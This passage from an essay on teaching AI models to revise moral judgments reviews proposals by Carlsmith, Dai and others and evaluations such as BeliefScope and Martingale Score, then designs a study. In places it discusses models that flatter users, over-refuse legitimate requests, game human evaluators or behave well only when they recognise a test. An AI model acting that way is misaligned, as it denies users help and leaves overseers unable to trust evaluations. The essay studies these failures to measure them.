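This proposal accepts the sceptic's third premise but avoids the conclusion, because the model no longer learns from the records alone. The proposal depends on people judging revisions well. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both hope that philosophy is easier to evaluate than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog notes that many readers can see that the philosopher Derek Parfit argues brilliantly, although few could write his books. The Forethought reader who objected to the example of the star also found it "not at all obvious" that philosophy is easier to evaluate.

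The comparison with mathematics suggests why it might fail. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one because the checker can go one step at a time and knows what a mistake looks like. Philosophers who admire Parfit often reject his conclusions, so they seem to recognise the quality of his reasoning without agreeing on whether he is right. Recognising the quality of reasoning is enough for some of what *g* requires, because a judge who doesn't know the answer to the moral question can still see that someone misread an objection or ignored half of it.

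Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised a different worry in a reply to Carlsmith. Human evaluations may become unreliable when a system far more capable than its judges is trying to score well on them. A milder version of this has already happened with a small model and an automated judge. After Google DeepMind trained the model on well-argued answers, its answers used "must" more often and contained fewer concessions.

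### A standard within the practice

Constructivists, who think that moral claims are true because a suitable procedure of reasoning would lead to them, can reject the third premise. Morality might work like English grammar, whose rules people can discover only from how others speak, write and correct each other. Language models learned those rules from text full of mistakes. If morality does work this way, records of people arguing and changing their minds already contain the standard for how moral judgments ought to be revised.

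Jiang and colleagues give a modest version of this reply. They say that if morality is only a construct of human beliefs, collecting judgments from many people can produce a consistent picture of their shared moral common sense, so developers needn't settle the metaphysics first. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if moral facts depend on what we would value under ideal conditions, they should be easier for AI systems to discover, because what people would value is an ordinary matter of fact.

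It would be a strange sort of ordinary fact, since nobody can put a person in ideal conditions and observe the result. Different idealizations also give different answers, as in Carlsmith's example of the galaxy-brained double. And morality differs from grammar: if nearly all speakers use a word in a new sense for long enough, that sense becomes correct, but slavery did not become right when nearly everyone accepted it. A constructivist can explain this by saying that people who accepted slavery were breaking their own rules of reasoning, for example by exempting themselves from a principle they applied to others. On this view, the standard is found in the practice but isn't the same as what most people do, so a model still has to distinguish people who followed the procedure from people who departed from it.

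### Might reasoning skill transfer?

A model might also learn to revise moral views without many moral records, by becoming good at reasoning in general. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science whose methods aren't starkly different from those of other sciences, and that it advances through the small contributions of many people. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if he is right, systems that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy.

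The post's author nonetheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai finds it suspicious that the same methods happen to work for both science and philosophy, since we understand much better how science makes progress. A reply to the post adds that logic and set theory give us an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and that philosophy has no comparable account.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared philosophy to the hands in early AI-generated pictures, which often had four or six fingers even when the rest of the picture was excellent. One ability can lag far behind the others. Image models have since become much better at hands, but AI may not improve as readily at philosophy, because an unnecessary premise in a moral argument is harder to notice than an extra finger.

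Some skills surely transfer. A model that reads carefully, knows the facts and notices contradictions will avoid many bad revisions. Carlsmith recommends training on related abilities such as legal analysis, forecasting and literary sensitivity. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that general reasoning may only make a system's views more coherent, so that a system that starts with the wrong views stays wrong. Tom, who thinks human pleasure justifies any animal suffering, could reason very well and come to accept hurting dogs for fun.

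### Carlsmith's proposal

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, set out a more specific approach in January 2026. He wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. He distinguishes the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it rather than some other kind. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable by default, though perhaps later than we need, so he worries mainly about disposition.

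This division weakens the sceptic's conclusion. Learning how people change their views includes learning how they change them at their best. A model trained on mixed records could learn to represent both the exhausted juror's change of mind and the abolitionist's, and to predict which of them thoughtful people would defend. The developer would then have to get the model to reason like the abolitionist. That takes much less data than teaching the difference from scratch, but it can fail even when the model can already tell the two apart. For example, a model might correctly predict that a thoughtful adviser would disagree with the user, but agree with the user anyway because its training rewarded agreement.

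Carlsmith would start shaping the disposition by training on examples of philosophical reasoning from the best human thinkers. He is less interested in academic papers than in people deciding on the spot how a concept applies to a new case. Suppose a surgeon must tell a frightened patient the odds. He will probably agree to the operation if she says that nine in ten survive, and probably refuse if she says that one in ten die. She doesn't want to manipulate him, but either wording will influence his choice. She considers giving only the figure he asks for, realises that her own leaflet prompted the question, and decides to give both figures and ask him to explain the choice back to her. A record of her thoughts would show someone extending the concept of manipulation to a case where no neutral wording exists.

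Such a record also has an advantage over most existing data, because the surgeon's reasons come before her conclusion. But few such records exist yet, and Dai doubts that people can ever produce them quickly or cheaply enough. He also warns that a model might pick up the surface of philosophical competence and miss important parts of it.

Carlsmith also suggests using AI systems to help people evaluate arguments too hard for them to judge alone, and inspecting how a model reached its answer. He would let models reflect on their own principles, and perhaps even modify themselves in a secure setting, so that researchers can study the results.

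Carlsmith doesn't propose to grade any of this by what people came to believe later, which is how *ProgressGym* scored its models. In forecasting, a developer can test a system on questions that resolve next month before trusting it about the next decade. Ethics has no such test. We can find out how moral thinking changes and where people come to agree, but that doesn't tell us whether they are right, so later agreement feels to him "much less like 'ground truth'". Agreement can still be some evidence, particularly when people reached it by different routes and had nothing to gain from it.

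### The ladder and the Shulman plan

Human judges will eventually meet arguments that are beyond them. The "escalating ladder" that Bentham's Bulldog describes is meant to deal with this:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers train the systems to improve.
2. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, the resulting systems will be somewhat better than the philosophers.
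3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

Developers could build several ladders and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

The ladder stops working if judging is no easier than producing at any rung. Small errors could also accumulate. If each rung had a 5% chance of adding a flaw the graders couldn't see, the chance of having no such flaws after ten rungs would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Separate ladders might converge because they all began with the same human texts and the same few philosophers.

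It is also hard to decide what to grade. The philosophers are supposed to reward good reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion, but Bentham's Bulldog allows that some conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, are so wrong that the reasoning must have failed. A grader who ignores conclusions might give high marks to a polished defence of slavery, while one who considers them will reward present-day opinion, which will then be passed up the ladder. Perhaps good reasoning doesn't lead to a single conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian, who judges acts by duties, may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

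In the researcher Carl Shulman's plan, as the same essay presents it, developers would train many superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions versus simple theories, or to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles. The developers would see which systems do best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers, or a mixture of them, moral questions.

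The plan fails if good reasoning about morality differs from good reasoning about physics. A system that drops an intuition whenever a simple theory contradicts it might do very well in physics, where theories that offend common sense have often turned out to be true. If the philosopher asked it about the enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living, it would tell her to accept the conclusion and ignore her repugnance. But its record in physics is evidence that human intuitions about space and time are poor guides, and gives her very little reason to think the same of her repugnance.

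A reader made a similar point on Forethought's site, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident of. The reader replied that someone still has to decide which answers count as right, and that we should also ask whether a system's methods seem plausible in themselves. This is good advice, but it leaves people to do much of the judging that the plan was supposed to do for them.

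Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60%" odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would likely at least get closer than humans do. The 60% figure is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. The second claim is easier to accept because it requires only that the systems avoid some of our errors without adding worse ones.

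### Copying philosophers without understanding them

All these proposals would teach a model to do something that nobody can fully describe. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai distinguished two ways of getting an AI system to do philosophy. In the black-box approach, the builders use the minds of human philosophers without understanding what those minds are doing. In the white-box approach, they would first have to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Training on revision records is close to the black-box approach, since it copies what philosophers do without a theory of why that works.

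Dai's later essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains what a model that copies human reasoning might miss. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to what one has read and thought. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from examples. Dai thinks there is too little training data for learning to propose them, and that the third part can't be observed.

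Ana's record illustrates the third part. It shows that she read Norcross and changed her view of factory-farmed meat, but not that she has since begun to notice leather shoes or become quicker to suspect an argument that happens to excuse her. Those changes may matter more for her next revision than the verdict about meat does, and a model trained on the record would have to guess at them.

A black box is also hard to test. One reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. Dai answered that the models may fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would test because nobody has yet realised they exist.

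Dai's argument is strongest for a system left to reason alone for a very long time, because small differences from human reasoning could add up. It is less worrying for a model that people consult about one argument at a time. Students learn philosophy by reading it and having their essays corrected, without anyone giving them an algorithm, and some become better than their teachers. The white-box approach would be safer if someone could make it work, but Dai saw no clear way to begin.

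### Who decides which changes were good?

People have to label the records, and they will disagree. Suppose a developer asks 100 people from many countries whether two historical changes were improvements. Ninety-eight say yes to the abolition of slavery, but only 55 say yes to easier divorce, which some see as an escape from miserable marriages and others see as harmful to children. A majority vote would give both changes the same label, and the model would not learn that 45 people objected to the second.

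Choosing experts instead of the public doesn't remove the problem, because moral philosophers disagree about most of the questions they study, and a developer who picks the best of them already relies on a view about what good moral reasoning looks like. In his reply to Carlsmith, Dai infers from this disagreement that much of human philosophy must be wrong, even within a single tradition. Developers must, it seems, either impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, reproduce the whole range of human traditions with all their errors, or find some compromise. Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy a system should follow to the older question of whose values it should have, and deliberately leaves both open.

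A developer can reduce the disagreement by asking labellers how someone changed their mind before asking whether the new view is better. People who disagree about divorce can agree that a man had no good reason to change his view if he did so because his drinking companions laughed at him. They can also agree that a woman who changed hers after years of working with separated families had at least a relevant reason. A model could learn a good deal from those labels without taking a side on divorce.

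Some disagreements are about the methods of revision themselves. A labeller who thinks scripture has authority will approve of a change that began with rereading a sacred text, and a secular labeller may not. The model should learn both labels and the reasons for each. If asked about such a case, it could explain what each view implies and what might persuade someone to move from one to the other. If it has to act, it should be less confident than it would be about slavery and prefer actions that people can later undo. This approach is itself a moral position, and someone who is certain of what scripture requires may find it too timid. But it leaves that person free to argue for their view, whereas imposing a single label would not.

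Training only on changes that nearly everyone approves of would provide the most reliable labels, but they would come mostly from disputes that have ended. A panel of respected Britons in 1780 would not have agreed that abolishing the slave trade would be an improvement, so a developer who waited for agreement would have had no label for that change while people were still arguing about it.

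## How could one test whether a model revises well?

To find out whether training on revision records worked, researchers can examine what led the model to change its views, whether the changes were predictable, and how good its reasons were. A model could pass any one of these tests without revising well. Comparing the model's final views with accepted ones won't help much, because people disagree about the open questions and the model has already learned the expected answers to the settled ones.

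### Reasons against pressure

A model should change its answer when it learns something relevant, not because someone pressures it. When evidence and pressure favor the same answer, it is hard to tell which one caused the change. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) separate their effects by adding evidence, pressure, both or neither to the same case.

In one of their scenarios, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics for symptoms that could be viral or bacterial. The table describes the four versions. The numbers are invented examples of the model's confidence that the patient should receive antibiotics.

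| | The clinic director only asks to hear the decision | The director wants antibiotics prescribed today |
|---|---|---|
| The file notes a provisional plan to prescribe, but no new finding | 40 | 55 |
| The file reports a culture full of harmful bacteria | 70 | 80 |

New evidence raises the model's confidence by 30 points without pressure and by 25 points with pressure, an average of 27.5. Pressure raises confidence by 15 points without the new evidence and by 10 points with it, an average of 12.5. The difference of 15 points measures how much more the model responds to evidence than to pressure.

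The full study has 36 scenarios from twelve fields, including medicine, finance and law. The evidence and the pressure favour the proposition in half of the scenarios and oppose it in the other half, so a model can't do well by always agreeing. The models answer with a probability, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) or a recommended action on a five-step scale. For choices and actions, the effect is the chance that an answer given with the evidence lies closer to the favoured conclusion than one given without it, minus the chance of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1.

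Guo and Cui ran all 36 scenarios on two small open models, with these results (95% intervals in brackets):

| Model and type of answer | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, probability | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama3.1-8B, probability | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
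| Llama3.1-8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Llama3.1-8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

Both models responded more to evidence than to pressure when they chose between opposing and supporting. Qwen's recommended actions, however, responded more to pressure. That result is uncertain, because the same model's actions responded more to evidence in a separate check. Different sampling settings may explain the discrepancy, since changing them altered other results.

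A model can score well on this test by opposing pressure, even if it barely responds to evidence. Llama's score, the effect of evidence minus the effect of pressure, was 9.2 points, compared with Qwen's 5.0. But evidence hardly moved Llama's average probability, and its high score came from moving away from whatever the director wanted. Guo and Cui therefore also record how far pressure moves a model in either direction. In a smaller set of 12 scenarios, telling a third model, Gemma3-12B, to ignore pressure reduced its tendency to follow pressure by 9.0 points but increased its total movement by 6.7.

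Some of the changes in the models' answers were noise. When asked the same question three times, Llama made the same choice each time in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% for Qwen and 99% for Gemma. A single pair of before-and-after answers from a model like Llama is therefore very weak evidence of revision.

Researchers would have to change several things about this design before using it on moral questions. Doctors agree that a bacterial culture is relevant to whether to prescribe antibiotics, but people in a moral dispute often disagree about what is relevant. Researchers could start with moral questions that depend on a fact, such as whether a fish feels pain when a farmer kills it without stunning it first. They could then move on to arguments that people on both sides accept as relevant.

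Pressure is also harder to isolate. The juror who faced eleven people with the opposite view had some reason to doubt herself, so a fair test needs a speaker whose opinion carries no information. *BeliefScope* compares evidence with no evidence, but moral discussion is full of bad arguments. The test also needs some worthless arguments, because otherwise a model that revises its judgment in response to anything resembling an argument could do very well.

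Even then, the test would mostly detect changes with the wrong cause, not changes of the wrong size, because nobody knows whether Norcross's argument should make Ana 10 or 50 points more confident that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong.

### Pressure over a whole conversation

People usually press a point more than once. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) simulated ten-turn conversations about situations in which two values conflict, such as protecting someone else's interests and advancing one's own. They steered three open models towards one of the values, either with instructions or by altering their internal activity. Another model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposing one. They tracked the steered model's values with a simple statistical model trained to recognise them from its internal activity.

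Without steering or pressure from the user, all three assistants favoured concern for everyone's welfare over power, and independence over security. They tended to move towards what the user wanted. But when the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the assistant's original preference prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Early effects often faded. For example, when Liscio and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to favour independence and the user pressed for security, its score started at 2.10 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn.

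A test that stopped after one answer would have missed this. But we can't tell from the experiment whether any of these models revised well, because Liscio and colleagues treat both values as legitimate and don't vary the quality of the user's arguments. A model was right to drift back to its original view if the user's argument was bad, but not if it was good. A stubborn model would look like one with integrity here, just as a contrary model did in *BeliefScope*. A language model played the user, and real people may be more persuasive or less persistent.

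### Predictable changes of mind

Hanson's argument about moral progress relied on the idea that a rational learner can't foresee the direction of her next change of mind. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If *b* is a person's present confidence in a claim, her expected confidence after seeing new evidence must also be *b*:

*E*[confidence afterwards | confidence now = *b*] = *b*

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They record a model's confidence in many claims before and after it reasons about them, then fit a straight line:

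change in confidence = *M* × (confidence before) + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that the model tends to become surer of what it already believed, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here are two invented models with the same starting views:

| Claim | Before | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 26% |
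| 2 | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| 3 | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Model A moves further in whichever direction it already leaned. Its changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, which gives a slope of 0.2. Model B's changes are +6, −6, −6 and +6, which have no linear relationship to its starting views, so its score is 0.

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, reviews of academic papers and value-laden questions from Change My View. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions gave positive scores. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for Change My View. A score of 0.103 means that a model that began at 80% gained about three percentage points more at each step of its reasoning than one that began at 50%. Telling models to think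 critically barely helped, lowering the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

In forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events, higher entrenchment scores went with worse predictions. He and colleagues could not show the same for paper reviews, and the questions from Change My View have no answers to check against. So the evidence that entrenchment damages moral judgment is indirect, although it would be surprising if entrenchment were harmless there.

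A model can score zero without revising well. It would score zero if it never changed its mind, or if it moved up or down at random. Different faults can also cancel out. If users' opinions are unrelated to the model's own, a model that always moves halfway towards the user scores −0.5, and enough entrenchment would bring that back to zero. Checking whether the user's opinion predicts the change would expose this, and He and colleagues suggest extending their method to sycophancy.

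Does the property make sense for someone who denies that there are moral facts? One defence of it is that people who violate it can lose money on bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true. Someone who is 60% confident in the claim should be willing to sell the ticket for 60 cents. If she will predictably be 90% confident tomorrow, she will then buy it back for 90 cents and lose 30 cents. But nobody would trade tickets on whether eating meat is wrong, because nobody could establish when they should pay out. This is as much a problem for moral realists as for people who deny that there are moral facts.

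Realists have a better defence. If someone already expects tomorrow's evidence to favour a claim, that expectation is a reason to be more confident in it today. Constructivists can say the same about someone who expects a suitable procedure of reasoning to support the claim. The defence fails for people who think that moral views express attitudes and describe nothing. For them, "80%" can only mean something like the strength of a feeling, and feelings can change predictably without anyone making a mistake. For example, expectant parents know that they will care more about their child after the birth.

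Still, even they might be uneasy about an attitude that grows stronger every time someone thinks about it, regardless of what the person thinks. They can use the score to detect drift, though it doesn't measure how rational a model is.

### Changes the model has not seen

Researchers could also hide the end of a revision record and ask a model to predict it. For a deliberative poll, the model would receive a participant's initial views, the briefing and a transcript of the discussion, then predict her views afterwards. For historical records, it would receive the state of opinion and the arguments at one date, then predict the state of opinion at a later date.

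A modern model already knows how history turned out, which weakens any test based on historical cases. *ProgressGym*'s Predict scores have much the same weakness, because a model could maximise them by holding modern views from the start. Testing on future events avoids this problem. A researcher could publish a model's predictions before a poll takes place, as Strimling and colleagues did with their own predictions before the General Social Survey.

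Raw accuracy would be misleading. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas twice, 14% of answers switched sides, so a model that always predicted "no switch" would have been right 86% of the time. The test should compare a model's accuracy with that baseline and separately check whether the model can identify the people who changed their answers.

A model that accurately predicts when people change their minds might still understand only psychology. It would get as much credit for predicting that an exhausted juror gives in as for predicting an abolitionist's change of heart. It helps to test whether the model can also predict which changes last. One could show it pairs of participants who both changed their minds over the weekend, only one of whom still held the new view a year later, after reading the best replies to it, and ask it to identify that person.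 A model that does much better than the 50% expected from guessing has learned something about which changes survive scrutiny, though some people also cling to their mistakes for years.

None of this shows that the model would follow the better pattern itself. It could predict the pattern without following it, just as a doctor who smokes can predict which patients will quit.

### The same arguments from different starting points

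If good arguments change a model's views, then copies that start with different views and are given the same arguments should often end up closer together. The test is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to say in advance which view is right.

It is fairly easy to give copies of a model different views. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to take sides in disputes such as whether a government should monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. A model might argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist, or with no assigned role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model supported the value most strongly when the prompt favoured it, least strongly when the prompt opposed it, and somewhere in between when the prompt was neutral. But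 a model playing a security official may drop the role as the conversation goes on, which would look as if it had been persuaded.

The results from *Model vs. User* raise a serious worry that copies of a model may converge whatever anyone tells them, because each tends to slide back to the same original leaning. A control group can measure this effect. Suppose one copy starts 20% confident that a practice is wrong and another starts at 80%, and after reading the arguments they are at 55% and 65%. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 10. If two other copies with the same starting points read about the history of bicycles instead and end up at 50% and 70%, their gap has shrunk to 20. The arguments then account for only 10 of the 50 points of convergence.

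Copies of one model also share blind spots, and they can agree for bad reasons. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, artificial users agreed because they listened to the same authority. Agreement between models from different companies would be better evidence, but those models learned from much of the same text.

Failure to converge is even harder to interpret, because in formal models of reflective equilibrium, simulated people often settle on different views even when they all follow the procedure correctly. It would probably be most useful to compare the effects of good and bad arguments. If good arguments bring copies of the model together and bad ones don't, the quality of the arguments explains some of the convergence.

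### Judging the reasoning

None of these tests examines the model's reasoning, but one could also read it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues suggest that we should expect of a model what we expect of each other in a society where reasonable people disagree. The model should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes.

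Most evaluations don't test whether a model revises well. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict. Only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information, which is often the right response to an argument.

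Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities made related proposals in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The main obstacle is what they call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in how language models work guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to contain.

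The philosopher Joshua May, another coauthor, described the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). The tests would use new and deliberately awkward cases, because models have already read the familiar ones along with the commentary. Researchers would repeat each case in different words and formats, and vary both details that matter and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May and his coauthors also want tests designed for particular cultures. May doubts that today's models are morally competent but thinks later ones might be.

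These tests are better at exposing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant material to 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features. The number of features they listed often changed, but the content stayed much the same. The paper cautions that this stability doesn't prove success. A model could list the right features every time and still weigh them badly.

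Fluent moral language is also a poor guide to whether a model revises well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* described a model that learned to sound more decisive, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all of 13 models used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of their size or how researchers prompted them. Some of these models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

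In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, describes a test that comes closer to testing revision. Users ask for help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, and the controls are requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. The test requires a model to recognise when a rule should give way, but not to rewrite the rule.

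### How far do expert judges agree?

The standards experts use to assess reasoning can be uneven. The MoReBench benchmark scores models against checklists that philosophers wrote for 500 published dilemmas. Leading models met only about 70% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that these scores had more to do with the task than with the models, so they asked models to write checklists too. Checklists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content in the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists were not general enough under the benchmark's own rule. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

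They conclude that the models reason considerably better than the benchmark suggested. This is fair to a point, but Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the method can hardly distinguish a small old model from a leading one, it probably measures the ability to list many plausible considerations, while reasoning well also requires deciding which of them matter most.

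Judges agree fairly well on simpler tasks. When Zhang et al. had two AI models and three students rate the values expressed in answers, the correlations between raters ranged from 0.74 to 0.80. Quality is harder to assess, and He et al. mention that when two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS independently judged the same papers in 2021, their decisions correlated at 0.58. Moral philosophers might agree even less about whether someone revised a moral judgment well, because they also disagree about the conclusions. Lazar notes that people's ratings often depend on irrelevant things such as length and style.

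Narrower questions should help here, as they do when people label records. For example, two philosophers who disagree about meat can both see that a model changed its view of pork for a reason that applies equally to eggs, but did not change its view of eggs.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Moral tests are especially prone to this problem because a stock dilemma followed by a request for a rating from 0 to 100 hardly resembles ordinary conversation. Lazar expects this problem to complicate a planned study of whether models would help people evade the rules of plainly illegitimate regimes.

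Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) found a related effect in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They gave models dilemmas in which someone's demographic group was either stated or left for the model to infer. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the group wasn't stated, even when the model inferred it correctly. The study didn't measure whether models recognised that they were being tested, but an explicit label is the sort of cue that could reveal a test of fairness. A model might likewise revise its judgment carefully when a prompt is explicitly about a moral argument, but simply agree with the user when the same argument comes up during another task.

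Researchers can give a model both an obvious test and a disguised version, then compare the results. If the model behaves well only in the obvious test, they should discount that behaviour. They can't rule out that the model also recognised the disguised version as a test, particularly if it doesn't say so.

### A study of puppies and pigs

A single study could combine the best parts of these tests. Its central case adapts Norcross's argument. Fred still torments puppies for the taste of chocolate. His neighbour keeps twenty-six pigs in identical cages and kills them in the same way, because she likes the taste of bacon. She raises and kills the pigs herself, which avoids disputes about whether one customer makes a difference. In the notation of *g*, the model receives a set of views *V* that condemns Fred and excuses the neighbour, then a message *n*, and has to give *V′*, what someone with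 those views should now think.

The researchers would write 80 cases with this structure, most of them about unfamiliar or invented practices so that models can't recite an answer. In half of them, the argument should make the person more lenient. For example, a man sees nothing wrong with widowers remarrying but condemns widows who do. A model that had merely learned to become stricter would fail the cases that call for leniency.

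Each case comes with six messages:

| Message | Content in the pig case | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Real argument | Pigs suffer as much as puppies in such cages, and no other difference excuses the neighbour | Condemn her, or find a difference that matters |
| Sham argument | Same length, tone and conclusion, but the reason is that both animals have four legs and appear in children's books | No change |
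| Real argument with pressure | The user adds that he is losing patience and expects agreement | Same as for the real argument alone |
| Sham argument with pressure | The sham argument, with the same demand | No change |
| Real argument, different facts | The argument is the same, but the neighbour's pigs live outdoors and die painlessly | No change |
| Unrelated text | A history of the bicycle | No change |

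The first four messages reproduce *BeliefScope*'s crossed design, with the sham argument as the control. Moral philosophers with opposing views would check beforehand that each real argument is relevant and each sham one worthless. One weakness of the pig case is that a clever model might read the sham argument, think of the real one on its own and change its answer. The model's explanation should reveal this, and the problem is less likely to arise with invented practices.

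The researchers train copies of one open model in three ways, with five training runs for each. The first group learns from 2,000 complete revision records, including many in which the person rightly changed nothing. The second learns only from the same people's final verdicts. The third learns from the full records with the reasons shuffled, so that each change comes with someone else's explanation. If shuffling makes no difference, the models learned nothing from the reasons. None of the records concerns animals or any other subject in the test. A copy without this training provides a baseline.

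**Measurements.** Before and after the message, the model rates the judgment about the neighbour, the principle, the judgment about Fred and six related judgments from 0 to 100. Some of the related judgments, such as one about keeping hens in similar cages, should change too, while others, such as one about keeping a pet pig, should not. The model writes its reasons before giving its final ratings. In half the conversations, the case comes up during an ordinary task, such as helping the neighbour write a leaflet for her farm shop.

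A delayed retest checks whether the model keeps its revised view. The researchers continue the conversation for 20 exchanges on other subjects, present the strongest reply to the argument for the revision, and ask the question again in new words. They do this instead of waiting a year, which would have no effect on a model whose weights don't change. They should also train some copies of the model on its revised answers, follow this with a large amount of unrelated training, and check whether they still hold the new view.

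One test is to have six moral philosophers rate 240 answers without knowing which model or message produced them. Three of the philosophers accept Norcross's conclusion and three reject it. An editor first makes the answers similar in length and style. The philosophers then judge whether the model understood the message, whether its reasons support the change, and whether it adjusted the right related judgments. They don't judge whether the final view is true. With three raters per answer and ten minutes per rating, this takes 120 hours, or 20 hours per philosopher. The answers include some written by people and some with planted mistakes, to check that the ratings reflect the quality of the answers.

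**Sample size.** The main measure is how much further a model moves for the real argument than for the sham one. In *BeliefScope*, the interval for Qwen's response to evidence was about 12 points wide with 36 scenarios, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between scenarios. For a difference between two models, this becomes roughly 19 × √2, or about 27. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

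(1.96 + 1.28)² × 27² ÷ 10² ≈ 77 cases

Eighty leaves a small margin. The five training runs also matter, because a single run can succeed by chance. If the records made no difference, models trained on them would have only a 1 in 32 chance of beating the models trained on verdicts in all five pairs of runs.

The researchers should publish in advance how they will interpret each result:

| Result | Interpretation |
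|---|---|
| Only models trained on intact records move much more for real arguments than for sham ones, with or without pressure | Strong evidence for revision learning |
| They also adjust the right related judgments, and the experts rate their reasons highly | Stronger still |
| They keep the original view but find a difference that the experts think matters | Also evidence for it |
| They move as much for sham arguments | They learned to give way to anything that resembles an argument |
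| They still condemn the neighbour when her pigs live well | They learned the form of the argument and ignored the facts |
| Verdict-trained models do equally well | The records added nothing |
| The effect disappears when the case is part of an ordinary task | They learned how to behave in a test |

A negative result could mean either that the idea was wrong or that there were too few records. To find out which, the researchers could repeat the training with 500 and 1,000 records. If the gap between real and sham arguments keeps growing as records are added, collecting more would be worth the expense. If the gap stays near zero, that would be fairly strong evidence against revision learning, at least for a model of that size.
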